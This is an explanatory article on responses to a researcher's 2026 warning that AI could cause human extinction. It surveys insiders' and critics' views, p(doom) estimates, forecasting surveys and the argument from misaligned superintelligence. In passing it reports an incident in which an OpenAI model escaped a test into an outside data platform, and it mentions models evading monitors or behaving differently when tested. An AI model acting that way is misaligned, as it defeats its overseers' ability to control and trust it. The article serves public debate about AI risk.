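# Skeptical and critical responses to Jacob Coxon's AI extinction warning

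## What Coxon said and who answered him

Jacob Coxon, a British AI researcher, resigned on 8 September 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. That night he wrote on the social network X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were "gambling with our lives." His posts drew more than 100 million views within about a day. Several of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him, and Anthropic defended its record. Officials, scientists and commentators raised a range of objections.

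Coxon is 27 and studied mathematics. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a new model learns from vast amounts of data. He joined OpenAI in July 2023, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). He left for Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety work, he told the Wall Street Journal in an interview that To Vima reprinted. The date of the move is unclear. TechSpot gives July 2026, but Coxon said in Axios' *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months, which would put the move around May. He also said he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. On either date, he spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI and only a short time at Anthropic. His job was to make models more capable, not to make them safe. He is therefore a good source on what his colleagues say to one another,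 but it is less clear that he is an authority on whether they are right.

### Four terms

Coxon wrote as if his readers already knew the field's vocabulary, and most of the dispute turns on four pieces of it.

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), OpenAI announced on the day Coxon resigned that an unreleased model had solved one of the hardest open problems in mathematics, which concerns the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid motion. Solving one such problem does not make a model superintelligent, because a superintelligence would also far exceed specialists in biology, engineering, hacking and persuasion.

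Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, which do the same in turn. Anthropic offered a partial example in June, when it said that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, The Irish Times (2026) reported. That is still some way from a system designing and training its own successor. SiliconANGLE noted on 9 September that no lab had announced a working version. Critics had already doubted Anthropic's suggestion that one might be near, as Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

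An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its makers intend and misaligned otherwise. A misaligned system can be dangerous without hating anyone. Sean Goedecke, in a blog post on what AI researchers fear, compares it to people who pave over an anthill to build a road, killing the ants without having anything against them.

p(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That wording covers much more than extinction, and people who quote such figures side by side are often comparing different disasters.

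### The seven posts

Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* prints the whole thread. Coxon began by announcing his resignation and accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence." He then told readers not to underestimate the technology. He said superhuman systems would soon be able to "hack anything," overturn any field overnight and acquire real power and resources, and that he saw no sign of progress slowing.

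In a widely quoted sentence from his third post, Coxon wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030 or so, though he gave no probability. He added that this was not a marketing stunt and that, if anything, executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press. He said he had heard the same people express those fears in private.

Coxon gave different reasons why people at OpenAI and Anthropic keep building AI. He said many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." People at Anthropic had, but they believed that no one else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack chat. He was blunter in the Wall Street Journal interview, where he contrasted engineers on MacBooks in San Francisco with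 the Manhattan Project's "bunker in the desert." He ended the thread by expressing some optimism about agreements between American labs, suggesting that stopping a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models, and appealing to lab researchers to speak up.

Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that in the more aggressive scenarios "things could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. But *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026), which draws on his conversations with WIRED and CNN, reports that he does not think today's systems threaten civilization. He fears systems that do not exist yet but that he expects soon.

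### Four claims that can come apart

Coxon's message contains four claims, and someone can accept any of them while doubting the others.

- The belief claim: many people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone.
- The risk claim: they are right, and AI might cause human extinction within years.
- The conduct claim: OpenAI and Anthropic are acting irresponsibly.
- The policy claim: governments should slow AI development, together if possible.

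Testimony from inside the labs can strongly support the belief claim, but it supports the risk claim much less, since sincere experts can be wrong about a technology that nobody has built. Darren Jones, a former UK Treasury minister, called for government action while leaving both claims open. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he wrote to the UN secretary-general and others that opinion ran from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype," and that "either way, governments must now step in."

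The conduct claim is the easiest to misread. "Neither company is acting responsibly" sounds like an accusation of negligence, and about Anthropic at least Coxon does not make one. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and WIRED that it was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. His complaint is that it is racing at all. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Axios, and he expects the corner-cutting to come. Proof that Anthropic is careful today would therefore not answer him. An outside assessment points the same way. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic the best overall grade in its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, a C+ against OpenAI's C, and gave both companies a D+ for existential safety. (Gonzales, who reports the grades, notes that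 the index took in evidence only up to 3 June, before the security incidents that both companies disclosed over the summer.)

### Support from inside the labs

Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X: "Jacob is correct here—we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the odds of that happening in the next ten years above 10 percent, which is his personal estimate, not Coxon's or Anthropic's. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to."

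Two qualifications in the reply got less attention. Hubinger said he thinks "the risk from present models is low," in line with Anthropic's own risk report, and that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which the company had said was happening faster than it expected. He also said he believes Anthropic "is trying its best." So he explicitly confirmed the belief claim and gave his own number for the risk, but he did not endorse Coxon's claim about conduct, and he stayed in his job. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the two men as facing the same reasoning about the race, which Hubinger found good enough to keep working under and Coxon did not.

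Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, posted a thread in which he stressed that he was not speaking for his employer. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes," possibly in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Coxon had attributed Anthropic's part in the race to a belief that others would be less responsible. Marks gave much the same explanation but added commercial incentives. Later in the thread, he wrote that developers cannot program an AI system to behave as they would like and have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

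Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate." People at OpenAI also voiced support. Julie Steele, of OpenAI's safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down. Paul Christiano, who once ran alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that week, wrote that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die.

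On the whole, the belief claim looks solid for "many people" and unproven for "most." The people who spoke out were volunteers, most of them from safety teams, where one would expect worried employees to gather, and Marks's remark about seniority is an insider's impression, not a survey. Still, they spoke under their own names, and some spoke about their current employer. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also describes dozens of people inside these companies, whom its reporters had been talking to for months, as "increasingly spooked and concerned." A July open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development gathered well over a thousand signatures from staff at the leading labs, including Coxon, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, though signing it did not commit anyone to a view about extinction.

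### Anthropic's response

Anthropic did not answer at once, but a spokesperson later told reporters that the company had "always been transparent that AI will bring both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks," and that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry." City AM adds that Anthropic pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it will slow development or strengthen safeguards. The spokesperson also said that the world would benefit if the industry adopted "a lawful, verifiable way to work together" on pacing the release of powerful models.

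Anthropic disputed only the conduct claim here, not the belief claim or the risk claim. Its policy position was fairly close to that of Coxon, who had just resigned. In June, the company had already called for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause development if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage.

The reply has gaps as a defense of the company's conduct. The spokesperson did not address Hubinger's statement that the company lacks a plan for superintelligence. The scaling policy is also weaker evidence than it was a year earlier because, as The Next Web points out, Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment from it in February 2026. Coxon had argued that competition would weaken such promises.

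### How far the posts traveled

Reported audience figures differ mainly because the number of views kept rising. Axios reported over 110 million views on 9 September and over 115 million in its interview with Coxon the same day. By 10 September, Fortune (2026) reported over 150 million. Huamani (2026) wrote in *'Gambling with our lives'*, a report for the Associated Press, that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but views can overstate the number of people because X can count the same reader more than once.

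By any of these counts, the reaction was much larger than earlier ones. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, with a very similar message, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?*, finds little new in Coxon's argument and looks to his audience to explain the difference. Americans had already turned against the industry over data centers, and in a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey 64 percent said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. Lichtenberg also cites what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a belief more plausible because they keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence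 for or against his claim about the risk.

Coxon's warning got politicians' attention. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell," and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

### The main critics

The most direct official rejection came from Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Defense Department. At a defense industry conference on 10 September, he said that it was easy to get caught up in this sort of "doom loop," and that the free market, industry collaboration and engagement with government could mitigate the harms. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* also reports that his department was in a court dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models and was moving its classified work elsewhere. The dispute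 is a reason to read his comments with some care, but it does not rebut them.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the industry's claims, takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously, but he told Business Insider that he knows of no realistic scenario for "actually killing all humans." His objection does not address the belief claim. A writer at The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, also grants that AI hackers will do plenty of damage, but complains that Coxon never explains how AI gets from hacking a website to destroying humanity. The same writer suspects an ulterior motive and emphasizes that Coxon had "just arrived at Anthropic a few months ago," which is true but omits Coxon's years at OpenAI.

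Emily Forlini, an AI reporter writing in Fortune, objected that the warning leaves the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next." Coxon made suggestions for labs and their staff, but she is right that he offered ordinary readers very little. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation. He also recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote that Anthropic's planned stock market listing must wait until someone had investigated the whistleblower's claims.

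Most critics of the belief claim see it as a sales pitch. Axios describes critics who accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating what their products can do, both to push up the companies' valuations and to bring about rules that protect incumbents.

| Critic | Position | Date (2026) | Claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emil Michael | Chief technology officer, US Defense Department | 10 September | Risk; policy, by implication |
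| Gary Marcus | AI researcher | Week of 8 September | Risk, as far as extinction goes |
| Writer at The Daily Wire | Conservative commentator | After 8 September | Risk, as unexplained; doubts Coxon's motives |
| Emily Forlini | AI reporter, writing in Fortune | 10 September | None outright; finds the advice missing |
| Cal Newport | Computer scientist and author | 9 September | None outright; hints at doubt about the timing |
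| David Sacks | Chair, President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Week of 8 September | None; wants the claims investigated |

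## The 10 percent estimate

Much of the argument over the risk claim has been about a number Coxon never gave. Evan Hubinger put the odds of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent, but people conflated the two men's statements almost at once. Within three days, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Business Insider, had credited the figure to Coxon and described him as one of Anthropic's top safety researchers, which he never was.

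"Above 10 percent" gives only a minimum, so someone who thinks the risk is 11 percent and someone who thinks it is 60 percent could both have written it. According to 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋为什么对“AI末日论”如此鄙夷* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the dispute, an OpenAI researcher who monitors AI agents gave a higher figure in the days that followed.

### A degree of belief

Hubinger's 10 percent is a credence, a statement of how confident one person is, given everything he knows. A person with a credence of 10 percent in an event finds it about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. An insurer can count past floods to estimate that 10 percent of the houses on a flood plain will flood within a decade, but Hubinger has no extinctions to count.

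Probability estimates have to follow two rules. They have to be consistent with each other, so extinction by superintelligence cannot be rated more likely than superintelligence itself. They also have to change with new evidence, by an amount that depends on how much more likely that evidence is under one view than under its rival. Neither rule determines the starting estimate, so two careful people can follow both and begin with estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

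The estimate also has an inner structure, because Hubinger's worry is a future superintelligence and not present models. (The 2026 International AI Safety Report likewise found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes.) So the 10 percent is roughly a product: the chance that a superintelligence arrives within ten years, times the chance that it then kills everyone. A 50 percent chance of arrival and a 20 percent chance of disaster give 10 percent. So do 80 and 12.5, or 25 and 40. (These pairs are illustrations, not Hubinger's own figures.)

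People who reject the total may dispute different factors. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, mainly disputes the first. He accepts that AI tools speed up AI research, but he expects human bottlenecks and the models' uneven abilities to reduce the effect. He calls his alternative "lossy self-improvement." Someone could agree with him and still think that a superintelligence would be lethal whenever it came.

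Axios suggests that people inside a lab can use a 10 percent p(doom) as shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology." To people outside, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. If Hubinger meant something closer to the first, his estimate is less informative than most readers assumed, though it's hardly reassuring either way.

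### No record to count

The simplest objection is that "nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction event," as Jake Gold wrote in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), and that no established field has a record of predicting one. Gold, an engineer who helped launch the social network Bluesky, contrasts this with COVID, when epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms. He says numbers like Hubinger's come only from prior beliefs and judgment.

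That describes the number accurately, but it doesn't quite follow that the number is worthless, because engineers have estimated the odds of unprecedented disasters before. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, when no large commercial plant had suffered one. The study broke the accident into steps, such as a pump failing and then a backup valve sticking, and estimated how often each step occurs. Critics attacked the margins of error, and part of the core at Three Mile Island melted four years later. But because the study showed how it reached its estimate, critics had specific steps and figures to dispute.

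No one can yet do this for AI extinction. Researchers can test some early steps, such as whether a model evades its monitors, but nobody has a failure rate for controlling a superintelligence. Gold's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats 10 percent as a measurement, but it applies equally to 0.1 percent, since the lack of a record does not favor the lower figure.

Gold also argues that Hubinger, who finished college in 2019, and Coxon, who has spent three years in the industry, are too inexperienced to be experts "in the strong sense many people assume." This is a fair warning to journalists, but inexperience explains little about the estimate, since Geoffrey Hinton, who is in his late seventies and shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gives much the same range.

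Gold wants to keep the warnings but drop the figures, arguing that "Warning people does not require a made-up probability." But without numbers, people can miss how much they disagree about a risk. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s, asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" in a report they had all approved. Their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent.

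Paul Christiano's statements show the same difficulty. In September he said he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term," as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

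The stronger adjective may mean that Christiano's estimate rose in those two months, or he may have chosen it to describe the same belief. Without numbers, it is impossible to tell. His statements also can't be translated into Hubinger's terms, because takeover is a different event from extinction, and his September warning about losing control was that "most people could die," not that everyone would. Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, supports the view that disaster may be close, but he has not endorsed a 10 percent chance that everyone dies.

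### Gut feelings

Hinton has been franker about these estimates than most of their critics. In August, about a month before the resignation, he told CNN that anybody who puts probabilities on AI catastrophe, himself included, is "really just making a wild guess" and offering a gut feeling. dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarizes an earlier interview in which he said of his own figures that "these numbers are all just gut feelings." The CNN remark came before Coxon's posts, so he was not retreating under the criticism that followed them.

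On 9 September, Hinton appeared on the BBC's *Newsnight*. According to 凤凰网, he said that 10 percent seemed a not unreasonable estimate, that nobody actually knows how to produce a reasonable one, and that it would be silly to say 1 percent. If nobody knows how to estimate the chance, it's hard to see why 1 percent is silly and 10 percent is acceptable. Hinton thinks the problem is so hard because people have never faced a technology that might soon be more intelligent than they are. That is a good reason to give a wide range, which would include 1 percent.

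The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, jointly concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust when the environment is regular and the expert has had many chances to learn from quick, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters meet those conditions when they sense that a floor is about to give way, but nobody meets them when predicting human extinction. Hinton's intuitions about neural networks may be excellent, and they bear on how fast AI will improve, but they carry less authority on what a superintelligence would do to humanity.

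Sources also differ on what the figures measure. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's 10 to 20 percent as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports it as the chance of "societal collapse." In the dig.watch interview, he gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. These cannot all be the same estimate, since a society can collapse and leave billions of people alive.

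Sebastian Benthall presses this complaint further in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026). He starts from a standard formula in risk analysis:

R = H × E × V

Here R is the risk, H is the probability of a hazard, E is the exposure (the value of whatever could be harmed) and V is its vulnerability to that hazard. Benthall finds the terms badly defined. He argues that "AI" is too vague to be a hazard, and asks which outcomes Samuel Marks of Anthropic meant by extinction "or similarly bad outcomes."

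The criticism works against Marks's phrase. It applies less to Hubinger because he wrote "kill all humans," and Lambert credits him for that clarity despite thinking the estimate useless. Hubinger's exposure term is everyone alive, but his hazard is vaguer because it is a system that does not exist, built by a process that nobody has yet completed.

### Made-up figures, and zero

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, discussed the subject at the All-In Summit in California in mid-September. According to 虎嗅网, he agreed that AI safety matters, said people should take the issues Coxon had raised seriously, and praised the courage it took to speak up. But he considered figures such as 10, 20 or 70 percent made up, and argued that being well educated and working in a lab does not enable anyone to calculate the odds of a civilization-level disaster ten years away. On Ezra Klein's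 podcast a week later, he said that the 10 percent was "not grounded on science" and added, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific."

The charge of invented precision fits some estimates better than others. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put p(doom) at 99.99 percent, which implies he can distinguish that probability from 99.9 percent. "Above 10 percent" is far less precise because it gives only a round lower bound. But Huang is right that people hear a percentage as the result of a calculation. Gold similarly says that audiences who hear the speaker's job title assume the estimate is an expert one.

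Huang supported his objection with a list of AI predictions that he said had all failed. One was Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should therefore stop training them. That forecast was badly wrong about the profession, since American diagnostic radiology programs offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025 and filled nearly all of them. Another prediction on the list, that AI would write 90 percent of code within 3 to 12 months, supports his objection less well. It was too early and too sweeping, but Claude was writing most of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, and being a year or so early about one drastic change doesn't show that the next one won't happen.

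Huang then said there is a "0% chance" that AI will end the world by 2030, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026). By the standard he applied to Hubinger, this forecast is weaker than Hubinger's. Neither has a past record to support it, but Huang's claims far more because it specifies a single probability, while "above 10 percent" covers most of the range.

Evidence also can't change a probability of zero. To update on evidence, a person multiplies their starting odds by a factor that reflects how well each view predicted what happened. Zero times anything is zero, so someone who really held Huang's view would remain exactly as confident after watching an AI system seize a power grid. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice against such certainties Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might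 be mistaken.

Huang may have meant that the risk is too small to bother with, as people usually do when they say zero. That is a respectable opinion, but it is still an estimate, and it needs an argument about how small the risk is. The two men are also talking about different periods, Huang about the years through 2030 and Hubinger about the whole decade. If Hubinger's 10 percent were spread evenly over the decade, about 4.4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. If he expects most of the danger later, after some years of AI self-improvement, fewer points would fall in that period. Their disagreement about the period Huang named could therefore come to a few percentage points.

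Other critics dismiss forecasts while making their own. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, calls any guess a wild one and then says that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust," according to Axios. Lambert calls estimating annihilation "useless" and puts the probability of complete extinction "so low it isn't worth discussing." Nathan Hamiel, who writes the blog Perilous Tech, calls the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026). Each of them has a probability in mind, or at least an upper limit. Lambert gives reasons for his view, as does Gary Marcus, whose objection concerns the steps by which extinction might happen.

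### Who does the guessing

The estimates that made news came from people who chose to work on AI, mostly on AI safety, and then chose to post. The science writer Philip Ball thinks working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more," according to the summary of Ball (2026), *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Lambert is less critical of the individuals but nearly as critical of their work environment. He and his friends outside the two companies agree that people there work with "a religious energy," and he thinks that living among colleagues who normalize such views will distort anyone's understanding of technical progress. He also concedes that many of these researchers have repeatedly forecast AI's capabilities better than he could have.

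Self-selection could skew the estimates at Anthropic in either direction. People who worry about AI may seek out the company, which would raise the estimates, but those who worry enough may refuse to work there or leave, as Coxon did, which would lower them. The critics aren't a random sample either. Huang, for example, sells the chips that AI companies are racing to buy. Avoiding this bias requires asking people who did not volunteer their views.

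In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in California, surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, roughly 15 percent of those contacted. Grace and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The median answer was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority with high estimates pulled it up. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the question.

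The survey's results give that objection some support. A second version of the question asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems." This is only one way the outcome in the first version could happen, so it cannot be more likely, yet the median answer was 10 percent, double the first version's. A third version added a limit of 100 years, and the median was 5 percent, the same as with no limit. Different respondents saw different versions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. Still, if a few extra words can double the median, the difference between 5 and 10 percent means very little.

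The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 80 experts on various catastrophic risks and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, debated their forecasts and were rewarded for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The median probability that AI would cause this by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, a gap that months of debate barely narrowed.

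The experts' and superforecasters' estimates cover 78 years, while Hubinger's covers ten. Spread evenly, the experts' 3 percent comes to about 0.39 percent per decade, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent to about 0.05 percent. Hubinger's minimum of 10 percent is about 25 times the experts' figure and 200 times the superforecasters'. Spreading the risk evenly is crude, but no plausible adjustment makes his view typical of the participants.

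In a smaller project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find out why such people disagree. They brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. Neither group had changed its estimate much, although both had read the other's arguments and could describe them.

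In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's shorter-range predictions against outcomes. In 2022 the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more, even though forecasting is their specialty. This error is relevant to the first factor in Hubinger's product, how soon very capable systems arrive, but much less relevant to whether those systems would kill anyone.

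*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), another survey directly relevant to self-selection, questioned 111 AI experts. Seventy-eight percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Either learning the arguments persuades people, or people who are already worried go and learn them, and a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

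| Who | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | Coming decades | 10–20% |
| Jensen Huang | AI ends the world | 2030 | 0% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5% |
| Experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
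| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Worried group, 2024 study | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | Median 20% |
| Skeptical group, 2024 study | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | Median 0.12% |

The surveys and tournaments show that concern about extinction extends well beyond Anthropic's safety team, which answers one version of the self-selection charge. People who publish AI research commonly put the chance at a few percent. These results don't support Hubinger's estimate, which is high for the field and covers an unusually short period. They also all predate the AI systems of 2026, and respondents might give higher or lower estimates now.

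### What ten years of survival would prove

Suppose nothing terrible happens by September 2036. Would that show that Hubinger was wrong? Hardly at all.

Start with the yearly risk. If the chance of extinction is the same every year, call it h, then the chance of surviving ten years is (1 − h)¹⁰. Setting that equal to 0.90 gives

h = 1 − 0.90^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1.05 percent a year. A world with Hubinger's level of risk would therefore look entirely normal in most decades, as would a world with a hundredth of it.

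Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent per decade gives humanity a 0.90 probability of surviving the next ten years, while someone who puts it at 0.1 percent gives a probability of 0.999. If humanity survives the decade, the odds favoring the first view over the second are multiplied by 0.90 / 0.999, or about 0.90. An onlooker who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right would then give the first a 47 percent chance and the second 53 percent. To reach odds of 20 to 1 against the higher estimate by waiting alone, the onlooker would need nearly 290 years.

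Very high estimates are easier to test. If someone put the chance of extinction within the decade at 90 percent and humanity survived, the odds favoring that estimate over the 0.1 percent view would fall to about a tenth of what they had been. If AI did kill everyone, nobody would be left to count that as evidence for Hubinger's estimate.

The constant yearly risk is a simplification, and Hubinger doesn't appear to believe in one. In his view, the danger is low now and rises if AI starts to improve itself. In that case, a decade without a catastrophe or superintelligence would be almost no evidence about whether superintelligence is lethal, though it would show that his timing was wrong if he had expected superintelligence by then.

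Evidence about the intermediate steps could help resolve the dispute. For example, a lasting failure to make capable models reliable might be three times as likely if AI is as dangerous as Hubinger thinks as if it isn't. Observing that failure would then triple the odds that he is right, a slightly larger shift than a century of survival would produce in the other direction. But the two sides would have to agree beforehand on how much the evidence should shift the odds. Hubinger sees a model that evades its monitors as a warning, while Lambert sees systems pursuing their assigned task in ways no one expected.

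### What a rough number can justify

Hinton told the Guardian in October that his estimate was meant to point to a serious risk, not to predict anything specific. If you were told that a bus had a 10 percent chance of crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus," as Constantin reports. The comparison holds if waiting is safe and another bus will come. But a patient with a failing heart may sensibly accept an operation that kills one person in ten. Whether AI is more like the bus or the operation depends on what it offers and what happens to those who decline it, and p(doom) measures neither.

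The exact probability hardly matters for cheap precautions. A 10 percent chance of killing about 8 billion people works out to an average of 800 million deaths, and a 0.1 percent chance to 8 million. Someone who thinks Hubinger's estimate is a hundred times too high should still want companies to secure their models, test them before release and let outsiders check the results, because those measures cost little compared with even 8 million deaths.

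The commentary on 虎嗅网 objects to this sort of multiplication because a tiny probability times a nearly infinite loss produces an unlimited obligation in the present. It traces the habit to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. If the loss includes every person who might ever live, one chance in a billion can seem to justify almost anything. Some arguments about extinction have this flaw, but Hubinger's estimate avoids it, since 10 percent is not a tiny probability and the deaths of everyone alive today would be an enormous loss.

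The case for a measure as demanding as a pause depends on how much it would reduce the risk, which can't be determined from the total risk alone. A coordinated pause might take the risk from 10 percent to 5. A pause by one careful company might leave it at 10, or raise it if a less careful rival took the lead. Many people at Anthropic stay in their jobs because of this reasoning. Two people who both believe Hubinger's figure can therefore disagree completely about the policy claim. Delay also does harm, for example by making medicines arrive later, and an estimate of extinction risk leaves that out.

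A legislature also cannot use p(doom) as a legal threshold. A rule that took effect at 1 percent would already be in force by the experts' estimate in the 2022 tournament, but not by the superforecasters'. Lawmakers could instead tie obligations to things that inspectors can observe, such as how much of its own research a lab has handed over to AI, or whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Hubinger and Huang could both help by saying what evidence over the next two years would lead them to double or halve their estimates, though Huang would first have to give an estimate above zero.

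## The path from misaligned AI to extinction

Hubinger's estimate is roughly the chance that a superintelligence arrives times the chance that it then kills everyone. The second probability depends on several steps, which Coxon didn't explain well. When CNN asked him how AI could lead to extinction, he cited a recent incident in which an OpenAI model got out of a test and into an outside data platform. Ball thought the interviewer should have replied, "That's all you've got?"

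That's a fair complaint about the interview, but the argument behind the warning is much older than Coxon's answer. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion," in which machines design ever better machines. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into a case for extinction risk in his book *Superintelligence*. Mohamed El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, traces the latest warnings back to Good and Bostrom and disputes each step of their argument.

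The argument has five premises:

1. AI far beyond human ability arrives soon.
2. It acts on goals of its own.
3. Some of those goals are not the ones its makers intended.
4. People fail to notice this, or fail to correct it.
5. The result is the death of everyone, not a lesser disaster.

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) defend a similar list in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. They argue that AI has no ceiling at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong goals, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. They do not list premise 4 separately, although critics have a lot to say about it.

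A critic needs to refute only one premise to defeat the argument from misaligned AI to extinction. Most of Coxon's critics focus on a single premise, though different critics choose different ones.

### Far beyond human ability, and soon

Premise 1 makes one claim about where AI is heading and another about how fast it is getting there. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the whole superintelligence view combines these two claims, so a skeptic can accept the first and doubt the second.

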